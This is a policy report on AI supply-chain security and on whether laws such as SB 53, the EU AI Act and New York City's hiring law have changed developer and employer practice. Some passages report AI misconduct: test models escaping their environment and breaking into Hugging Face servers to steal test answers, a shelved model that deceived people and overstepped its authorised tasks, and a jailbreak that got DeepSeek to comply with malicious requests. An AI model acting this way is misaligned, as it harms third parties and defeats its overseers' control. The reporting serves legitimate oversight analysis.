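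Some policy analysts see a role for the law. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues in its guest commentary that buyers often lack the bargaining power or technical knowledge to check suppliers, while regulators struggle to enforce rules across borders. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "grey zones" for parts of the supply chain where responsibility is unclear, such as open-source software, outsourced data labelling and models that somebody else trained. These descriptions are reasonable, but a buyer can lack bargaining power over a supplier in its own country, and responsibility for open-source software can be unclear there too.

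National borders may matter more for how countries respond to security flaws than for how the flaws spread. In the Atlantic Council report *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Sherman (2025) warns that countries will find it harder to act together against bad practices if their laws define AI data very differently.

Differences in legal duties between actors in one country seem more important than differences between countries. People who upload free models and the hubs that host them have hardly any legal duties, while a firm that sells a product built on such a model may be liable for the result. But giving uploaders the same duties as the firm could stop volunteers from sharing useful models. RUSI's commentary suggests voluntary standards for low-risk uses and firmer requirements for defence and essential services. Existing requirements in those fields only partly cover AI models and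 services from outside suppliers.

### What each remedy would have stopped

Another attack came in May 2026, when TeamPCP published a malicious version of a software package from the French developer Mistral AI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, Mistral never released that version. To compare the remedies, the table gives a rough judgement of what would have prevented harm in each case.

| Remedy | Fake Mistral release | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Flagged sentiment model |
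|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures | Probably | Perhaps | No | No |
| Keeping to a fixed, older version | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Component inventory | No, but faster clean-up | No, but faster clean-up | No, but faster clean-up | Only if someone compared it with the warnings |
| Safer loading defaults | No | No | No | Often |
| Questioning suppliers | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Perhaps |

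#### Signatures

A developer can digitally sign a model or software release so that users can check that it came from the developer and hasn't been changed since. This would help users detect if someone had replaced a model on a hub. That risk is realistic, since Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its production infrastructure (Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*). The developer, not the hub, would need to control the signing key.

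A signature proves who released a file, but not that the file is safe. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version in October, so a user who checked the signature would have been reassured. Similarly, a valid signature on the sentiment model would confirm only that the flagged file was the one its author uploaded.

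Few programmers seem to check signatures on models. Nguyen and colleagues found no such checks in the patterns they studied, but their sample includes only programs that use flagged models, which more careful programmers may have avoided.

#### Fixed versions

Programs often install the latest version of each component automatically. A program that names one exact version avoids a malicious update until someone chooses to install it. Of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM in March, 88% had version settings that allowed the malicious releases. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* quotes LiteLLM's statement that customers who used its official container image were safe because that image specified exact versions. In October the attackers also published malicious container images, but anyone who kept using an older image avoided them.

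Waiting a day before installing new releases would also have been enough in both cases, because LiteLLM's malicious versions were online for less than three hours. But waiting would also delay urgent security fixes. A firm could make an exception for those, though attackers might then describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. None of this helps if the component was flawed from the start, as with the sentiment model.

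#### Component inventories

An inventory lists everything inside a product, including components of components. A company can use it to check quickly whether it uses a compromised version of a component, though the inventory can't block an attack. The speed matters when an attacker starts testing stolen credentials within hours.

The US government recognised the importance of software inventories in 2021, while Britain has relied more on guidance, according to RUSI. AI inventories would also list models and datasets. Nguyen and colleagues consider these inventories too immature to record security information well. They want them to include machine-readable warnings that pass from a model to its adapted versions. The small firm would then see a warning about the sentiment model even if it had downloaded someone else's adapted version.

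Many companies would start with little information. In a survey for the report by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of participants (about 14 people) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations.

#### Safer defaults

Software could refuse to open risky model files unless the programmer explicitly allows it. It could also show the hub's warning when a program requests a flagged model. These safeguards look like the most promising remedy for flagged models because they protect people who never think about security. Many AI frameworks also rely on the same few download functions, so changing those could protect many programs at once.

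Safer defaults are spreading, as PyTorch's change shows, but programmers can override them. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where code expressly allowed a flagged model's repository to supply code for the program to run, so these programs would remain exposed. Safer loading also cannot remove a backdoor trained into a model or reveal poisoned training data.

#### Supplier checks

Sherman recommends that organisations "Know Your Supplier" by checking that the companies they depend on have good security. He finds that ordinary measures, such as access controls, monitoring and encryption, already address many risks to AI data. Both attacks on LiteLLM involved stolen credentials, so they fall largely into this category. Poisoned data and backdoors need different methods, such as filtering training data and testing how a model behaves.

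A questionnaire would probably not have uncovered LiteLLM's forgotten key. In September the company could have truthfully described its rebuilt release process, and a customer would have had no reason to ask about a file from May. Supplier checks may work better for putting pressure on suppliers than for finding flaws. Meta could pause its work with Mercor, and in the survey 28% of participants, or about five people, said their organisation had changed suppliers over trust or compliance. A small firm that uses a stranger's free model has no contract to cancel, though it can choose another model.

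### EU product-security law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to making these remedies compulsory. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting from September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, manufacturers must also:

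- sell products with secure default settings
- keep an inventory of at least their products' main components
- take due care when they use other people's components, including open-source ones
- fix security flaws throughout a set support period

These duties would have done little to prevent the attacks of 2026. Only the reporting duty had started by October, and LiteLLM had removed the malicious versions within hours, well before a 24-hour deadline. The later duties could have more effect on flagged models. A manufacturer that built a flagged model into its product without checking the hub's public warning would struggle to argue that it had taken due care.

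The Act generally doesn't cover people who share open-source software without a commercial purpose, so the stranger who uploaded the sentiment model would probably have no duties under it. It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as software on their own, since they are numbers rather than program code. This matters less once a manufacturer builds the model into a product, because the manufacturer is responsible for the security of the whole product.

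Whether the Act covers the hospital chatbot would depend on how the small firm sells it. The Act would normally apply if patients install the chatbot as an app, but probably not if they use it only through a website, because the Act mostly excludes services that run entirely online. If the chatbot is a medical device, medical device law applies instead. The AI Act would then add a duty to protect a high-risk chatbot against poisoned data and tampered models, but not before August 2028.

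## What safety laws have changed at the largest developers

The largest developers have published more about safety since the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 took effect. There is much less evidence that these laws have made them test their models more thoroughly or release them more carefully. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess the effects on practice in detail, and researchers have since mostly measured what companies write.

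### How to tell whether a law changed practice

Comparing a developer covered by a safety law with a similar developer outside it helps to separate the law's effect from other causes of change. Suppose the covered developer tested its models for six dangerous abilities in 2025 and nine in 2026, after the law took effect. The law may have caused the increase, but the developer's models also became more capable, which is a reason to test more with or without a law. If the other developer increased its tests from six to eight over the same period, the law would explain only one of the three extra tests, assuming both developers would have changed by the same amount without it.

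It is hard to find two similar frontier developers where a law covers only one. Few companies train the largest models, and those that a law doesn't cover usually differ from the others in size, country or business. California's $500 million revenue threshold could allow a comparison between companies just above and just below it, but there are probably too few of them. If developers follow the strictest rules everywhere, there is no unaffected group to use for comparison. Developers may also change their practices before a law comes into force, so a comparison that begins on the official date would miss part of the effect.

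A developer that became more careful in spring 2026 may have been reacting to Anthropic's Mythos model rather than to SB 53. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House responded with a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release, as CSIS recounts.

### New documents for new laws

Developers began publishing safety frameworks before the laws that now require them, so SB 53 can't explain why most of these frameworks exist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first ones to September 2023 and lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later.

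The laws have more clearly changed the kinds of documents developers write. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) appeared less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to the website TensorFeed, Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. AESOP Academy (2026) describes the new document as an attempt to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code.

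Given the timing and the content, the law is very likely the cause. But having two documents could weaken the law, because a developer could put only promises that are easy to keep in the compliance framework and leave bolder ones in the voluntary policy, which it can revise as it likes. It is unclear whether California could fine a company for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

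### Changes to old promises

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code must send each framework update, with a changelog, to the AI Office within five business days.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) follows 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and examines whether the companies' own accounts would tell a reader what had changed. Companies published some account of the changes for eight of the revisions. For 64% of the material changes in those eight, the account did not identify both the commitment and the direction in which it had moved. For 30%, the account did not name even the general type of commitment.

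Most changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds was previously AI that substantially speeds up research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. The new version drops the number and refers to "historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

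Zhu also split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Accounts missed 60% of changes before that date and 67% after it. But the two groups contain different companies, so this is a poor test of the law. Only three developers have revisions from both before and after the date. The table gives their figures, calculated from Zhu's counts.

| Developer | Changes missed by the company's account, before 2026 | Changes missed, 2026 | Existing commitments weakened, removed or moved, before 2026 | The same, 2026 |
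|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% | 82% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% | 71% | 38% |
| xAI | No account | No account | 59% | 71% |

The last two columns show the share of existing commitments that changed, excluding new ones. Google DeepMind improved on both measures and Anthropic got worse on both, which would be surprising if SB 53 had a large and uniform effect. With so few revisions, a small effect in either direction could easily be missed. Anthropic's figures exclude five revisions for which it published marked-up copies showing every change.

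Another weakness is that versions of Anthropic's Claude did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a change had been fully or only partly announced, but matched much more closely on whether it was material.

Zhu concludes that the laws require the wrong thing, because a company can give honest reasons for a revision without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their promises. That would make revisions easier to check, but companies could still weaken their promises.

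The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some of the pledges now depend on what competitors do. Competition seems a better explanation for these changes than the law, though companies might also promise less because the law now makes their promises binding. The law is unlikely to be the main reason, since OpenAI adopted its clause on competitors in April 2025, five months before California passed SB 53.

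### Testing before release

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also gives some evidence about what developers do. An expert panel grades companies separately on their published frameworks and on the tests they have run on their current models. This edition came out in December, just before SB 53 took effect, and the next came out the following July.

| Developer | Framework, December 2025 | Framework, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
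|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ | D | D | D- |

Anthropic's grade rose for its framework but fell for its testing. Only Meta improved on both. A lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company tested less, because the panel gained a member and reviewers may expect more as models become more dangerous. But the grades provide no evidence that SB 53 improved testing across companies in its first five months. The EU could not yet fine anyone when evidence collection ended on 3 June.

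No company had run trials to measure how much the flagship models in the index help people cause serious harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after broad internal use. SB 53 doesn't require any of these tests. It requires a large developer to summarise the assessments that its own framework calls for, so a company whose framework calls for modest tests can comply by reporting those.

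### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

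OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy and relied on proxies and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

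Before 2026 this dispute would have been about a voluntary policy, but now OpenAI could be fined up to $1 million for each violation. However, the law lets developers write their own rules, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. If California accepts OpenAI's reading, other developers will have a reason to keep their own frameworks vague.

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Bonta was building a programme that month to hold AI companies to account, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). California doesn't seem to have announced any penalty under SB 53 since then.

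### An escape that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and about 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its internal testing, the broadcaster KQED reports.

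SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Fifteen states then demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

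Companies made these disclosures voluntarily, so the number of reports filed under SB 53 would be a poor measure of how open developers are about incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California still needs to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until the governor signed it, but in August it asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under its proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. It had already faced the embarrassment of disclosing its own incident, and a stricter law would make its competitors disclose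 theirs.

### Signing or refusing the EU code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed the whole EU code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign any of the code.

Meta did not sign, but its overall score in the Future of Life Institute's index rose from 1.10 to 1.32 between December and July, on a scale that goes up to 4.3. The score of xAI, which did sign, fell from 1.17 to 0.65. These changes are not what one would expect if signing made companies safer. Meta also rewrote its framework in 2026. Zhu counts 57 new commitments in it, more than in any other revision in the study, along with 13 existing commitments that Meta strengthened and 11 that it weakened.

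xAI's revision of June 2026 contained 44 material changes, and Zhu found no public account of them. That alone doesn't show a breach of the EU code, because the changelog goes to the AI Office and the company need not publish it. SB 53 does require published reasons for a material modification, but it doesn't define the term, and Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law.

The comparison between Meta and xAI is weak, though, because the new edition of the index added indicators for major safety incidents and military use, and reviewers marked xAI down for the sexualised images that Grok produced. Meta also answered the institute's survey this time, while xAI did not. The AI Act and SB 53 bind large developers, including Meta, whether or not they sign the code, so comparing Meta with the signatories can test the effect of signing but not the effect of the law.

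The companies also differed in their attitudes to regulation before the code existed. Meta lobbied against SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill, in 2024. The next year it opposed New York's RAISE Act through several industry groups and asked for a federal law to override state ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). If Meta had done worse than the signatories, its general attitude to regulation could have explained the difference just as well as its refusal to sign could.

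### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers since 2023 on how much they disclose, not on how safe their models are. Each company gets one point for each of the 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it after release.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies for transparency. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM got 95, the index's highest score so far, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources, and the use and effects of their models.

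Part of the fall comes from changes in the method. The researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and added companies they had not scored before, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Every company supplied its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

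Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is very weak evidence of what the code achieved, because scoring had ended by October 2025, about two months after the EU's duties began and before SB 53 took effect. More open companies may also have been more willing to sign. Some signatories' scores still fell sharply, with Mistral's dropping by 37 points and OpenAI's by 14. The score of Meta, which did not sign, dropped by 29.

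The type of customer a company sells to seems to explain more of the differences in scores than the code does. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which often want documentation before they buy. The 2025 scores are more useful as a baseline. Scoring the same companies again on the same indicators would test the laws much better, now that SB 53 is in force and the EU can issue fines.

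### American, European and Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute's scores do not follow the strictness of each region's AI law.

| Developer | Home country | December 2025 | July 2026 | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK, owned by a US company | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
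| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | Not scored | 0.33 | No |

Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, which has the broadest AI law. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American companies, is wider than the gap between the American and Chinese averages. A developer's home country is also a poor predictor of which laws apply to it, since any developer that sells models in the EU has to follow the AI Act there.

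The scores may be unfair to Mistral because the index relies heavily on public documents and Mistral did not answer the survey. METR explains that under the EU code, a company must give its framework to the AI Office but must publish a summary only if this is needed to deal with systemic risk. Mistral could therefore have a framework that only the regulator has seen, in which case the index would not reflect one of the code's main effects.

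The index also gives credit for signing the EU code and for supporting safety regulation. This is reasonable for judging a company's general attitude, but it makes the overall score a poor test of whether signing improves safety.

In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), the US government's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre belongs to the US Commerce Department, which wants American models to win customers abroad, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

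The laws can't easily explain these results either. The centre published them in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect and only weeks after the EU's duties began. China had already had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, but those rules deal largely with the content that people in China see, rather than with whether a model resists an American tester's attempts to trick it.

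One likely reason for the gap is that the leading American developers can pay for large safety teams and many rounds of testing. These developers also have more capable models, so they have more dangerous abilities to guard against and face more pressure from governments and customers to do so. Chinese developers often release their models' weights, which lets anyone run the models without the filters a company can put around its own service. To isolate the effect of law, researchers would need to compare developers with similar budgets, models and release policies under different rules, and there may not be enough of them.

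### Did the laws only copy what companies already did?

There is a good case that safety laws have mostly codified what the largest developers were already doing. Lawmakers acknowledge in SB 53 that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance rules and cases, reproduces the passage. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. In July 2025, for example, lawmakers amended SB 53 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but later removed the requirement.

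CSIS doubts that the similarity between American and European rules is a Brussels effect. The same companies, academics and campaigners advised lawmakers in both places, so laws and company policies developed together. This makes it harder to tell which caused which, because a developer may have adopted a practice while helping to write the rule that later required it.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 against ten principles, including safety, accountability and the handling of data, and finds that the law doesn't fully meet any of them. One of its criticisms is that developers have to disclose their intentions but don't have to show that their models are safe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summed up the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about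 it.

A law that requires what companies already do can still be worthwhile if it keeps them from stopping. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because it holds developers to their safety commitments. A legal duty would matter most when a competitor is about to release a better model, because that is when voluntary promises are most likely to fail. The law may have more effect on companies that were behind. Anthropic had little to change, but Meta's framework became considerably fuller as the legal deadlines approached.

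SB 53 also adds duties that weren't standard practice, such as regular reports to the state on the risks of models that developers use internally. Singer and colleagues present the law partly as a way to gather evidence for better laws later, with companies disclosing what they do and government checking it. On this view, the lack of improvement in testing doesn't yet show that the law has failed. But the approach depends on the government doing the checking. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gave California an early opportunity to do so, and there is no public sign yet of what it concluded.

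Researchers could test the two views against each other once developers have made more revisions. If making promises binding matters, developers should weaken parts of their frameworks less often when SB 53 requires those parts than when it leaves them to the developer. Zhu's data record each change separately, so researchers could sort the changes into these two groups.

### Releases that OpenAI held back

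Company policy has affected at least some releases more visibly than the law has. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that training on hold. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had already slowed development of a model called Astra because of critical cybersecurity risks. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to take any of these steps.

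In September OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

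No regulator is known to have ordered this, and neither SB 53 nor the EU code sets a maximum level of deception for released models. The law could still have influenced the decision. If the standards were in OpenAI's published framework, releasing the model anyway might have broken SB 53. Under the EU code, OpenAI would also have had to explain to the AI Office why the model's risks were acceptable, and by then the EU could impose fines. But a Californian fine of $1 million is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a flagship model, so it is unlikely to have been decisive. The July attack had also given OpenAI strong reasons to be careful, apart from the law.

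Whether to slow down is up to each developer. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading developers were in a position to ease off, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" SB 53 would require a developer to slow down only if the developer's own framework said it would.

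## What AI laws have changed among small developers and employers

The largest AI developers have legal teams, and watchdog groups study what they publish. AI laws can also apply to a student who uploads a model to Hugging Face or a company that buys software to sort job applications, but far fewer people check on them. Researchers who looked for signs that such developers and employers follow these laws have found few. They have also found that outsiders often can't tell who the laws apply to.

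### Searching Hugging Face for the AI Act

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, November 2026) examines references to the EU's AI Act in public material on Hugging Face, where each repository holds a model, a dataset or a demo application. It covers repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The researchers searched about 4.2 million repository cards, which describe what a repository contains, as well as one million discussions and the notes attached to 73 million changes, known as commits.

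The search produced 3,332 matches for the Act's name, number or abbreviation. More than half were irrelevant, mostly because "AIA" is also the language code for Arosi. Removing these and any text not in English left 1,567 genuine mentions. Of these, 1,394 were on cards, so about one card in 3,000 mentions the Act.

Two people independently sorted the matches into categories. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That figure includes the irrelevant matches, which were presumably easy to agree on. For discussions alone, kappa was 0.79, which is still fairly good.

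| What the mention does | Cards (1,394) | Discussions (41) | Commits (132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States compliance or who is responsible for it | 81% | 39% | 48% |
| Explains the Act or uses its text | 10% | 17% | 26% |
| Offers a tool for complying | 8% | 7% | 27% |
| Claims that the Act does not apply | 0.6% | None | None |
| Alleges a violation | 0.2% | 37% | None |

Statements about compliance or responsibility make up 94% of the mentions on model cards. Among demo applications, the largest group of mentions (44%) comes from tools meant to help other people comply, such as programs that check a model's documentation.

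### Statements about who is responsible

Most of the statements are a sentence or a paragraph long. One card says that users in the EU acknowledge that EU rules, including the AI Act, apply to their use of the model. Another warns that a system "may qualify as a high-risk AI system". Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements deal more with who is responsible than with how to comply. They present these as examples and did not count how many cards pass responsibility to users, so nobody knows how common that is.

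A developer can be legally correct to state on a model card that responsibility lies with the firms using the model. A small firm that builds a hospital chatbot on a downloaded model is the chatbot's provider, whatever the card says. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't use the card to hand over its own duty to summarise the training data. Such a statement also doesn't help the small firm, which needs to know where the model fails.

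Nine cards include a claim that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. In one, the owner argues that the model isn't general-purpose because training it took fewer than 10^23 operations. That figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and the Act's own definition has no computing threshold. Even if the owner is right, somebody could still build the model into a product that the Act covers.

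A few signs suggest that some developers did more than write a statement. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion retired versions 2.0 and 2.1, partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act". They also wanted to simplify their range of models, so the Act may only have sped up a decision they would have made anyway. Some commit messages describe changes made to satisfy the Act, such as adding an audit trail, but the researchers read only the messages and did not check the changes themselves.

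Users could in principle do some of a regulator's work by reporting violations. Users alleged violations in fifteen discussions, but a single user opened ten of them. Others reported that user for spam in three cases, and the repositories' owners hid two of the discussions. Most of the other complaints concerned licences and copyright.

### Why silence proves little

Many developers with public repositories probably have no duties under the Act at present. Their repositories may hold a small single-task model, a test file or a copy of somebody else's work. The open-source exemption removes some of the duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Developers that do have duties need not mention the Act on their model cards. They can keep their technical documentation for regulators and publish their copyright policy and training-data summary on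 their own websites.

About 2 million models on Hugging Face have cards, and 955 of these cards carry a statement about compliance or responsibility. That could be a high or low response rate, depending on how many of the models have legal duties. If one in a thousand did, there would be about 2,000 such models, and nearly half would have responded. If one in ten did, less than 0.5% would have responded. Both estimates assume that the people who wrote statements are the ones with duties, but some of them may simply be cautious.

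Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that silence doesn't prove non-compliance, but they conclude that the gap "requires immediate action". The count doesn't support a conclusion that strong. They argue more convincingly that some publishers may wrongly believe they get the open-source exemption just by uploading a model. The exemption depends on a suitable licence, and an earlier study they cite found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared one in a form that software can read.

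Some small developers may also be dealing with the Act elsewhere. Tao and colleagues studied 12 online tools for checking compliance with it and report that one had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Some of the visitors will have been lawyers and students, but the traffic still suggests much more interest in the Act than the cards do. When the researchers ran six invented cases through eight of the tools, the reports often failed to establish the user's legal role, and repeated legal duties without explaining what to do next. A developer without a lawyer might get a risk label from one of these tools and wrongly believe they had complied.

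### What the cards leave out

Cards can contain the information that the Act calls for without mentioning the Act. In *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI supply chain* (2026), which Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise, Kapitsaki examined the content of the cards of 11,682 popular datasets. Only 3.47% (about 400) described the source data, and 6.81% (about 800) had a section on bias and limitations.

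These low figures mean that a provider who relies on a public dataset will often have to find out where the data came from without help from its card. They don't show that anyone broke the law. Kapitsaki compared the cards with requirements related to Article 10 of the Act, which covers the data behind high-risk systems. Once those requirements apply, they will bind the provider of the system, not someone who only shares a dataset.

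*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test scores. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% mentioned bias, often superficially, while only about 20% mentioned interpretability, meaning how well people can understand the model's workings. The cards were also hard to compare, with information on how to use a model appearing under 97 different headings.

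The paper also describes an automated system that searches the web for a model's documentation and has three language models grade it, using a scale based partly on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. On 50 models, it gave xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80% and most providers less than 60%. The apparent gap between large and small developers may reflect unreliable grades. At about the same time, xAI got 14 points out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The two scales cover different things, but xAI's scores differ so much that it is risky to conclude much from either one alone.

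Large organisations also leave out licence documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets from well-known organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. All were labelled with licences that let people reuse the work freely but normally require the licence text and a copyright notice. Only seven (1.5%) included both. Google has many lawyers, so a lack of legal help can't fully explain poor documentation.

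These studies don't show what the AI Act changed, because they do not follow the same cards over time. The closest comparison is the share of models that have a card at all, which was less than half in an earlier study by Liang and colleagues and 66% by September 2026. The law might have contributed to the increase, but some software now creates cards automatically, and a card can be nearly empty.

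### New York City's hiring law

Laws can also place duties on organisations that use AI. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

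The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group. If the software puts forward 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might face a claim under other laws.

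Most employers rent this software from another company, which trained the model and holds much of the data needed to test it. That company has no duties under the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study of the law, explains that the city regulated employers because it has power over those within its borders but not over software developers based elsewhere.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

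For the study, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for the bias audit and the notice to candidates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
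| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The sample came mainly from organisations that had hired Cornell graduates, and it included popular internship providers. Many of these employers are probably large, so small firms' lack of resources is unlikely to explain the result. The students may also have missed some notices, because the law allows employers to send them directly to applicants, and the students did not apply for jobs.

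The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human judgement, so some of the 95% of employers without an audit may not have broken it. Two employers could use the same software in nearly the same way, and only one of them would need an audit. Applicants and researchers can't see how much weight a manager gave to a score, so they can't tell whether an employer without an audit has broken the law or never had to follow it. The study calls this "null compliance".

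Employers used this discretion. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, explains that the law does not cover employers if human managers play the predominant part in the decision. This gives employers a reason to describe their decisions as human-led without changing how they make them, and applicants benefit only if managers actually start reading applications more carefully.

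One employer told the researchers that it used such hiring software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City. This is the clearest change of practice in the study, and it resembles geoblocking a product. Applicants elsewhere still faced the software without the protection of a published audit.

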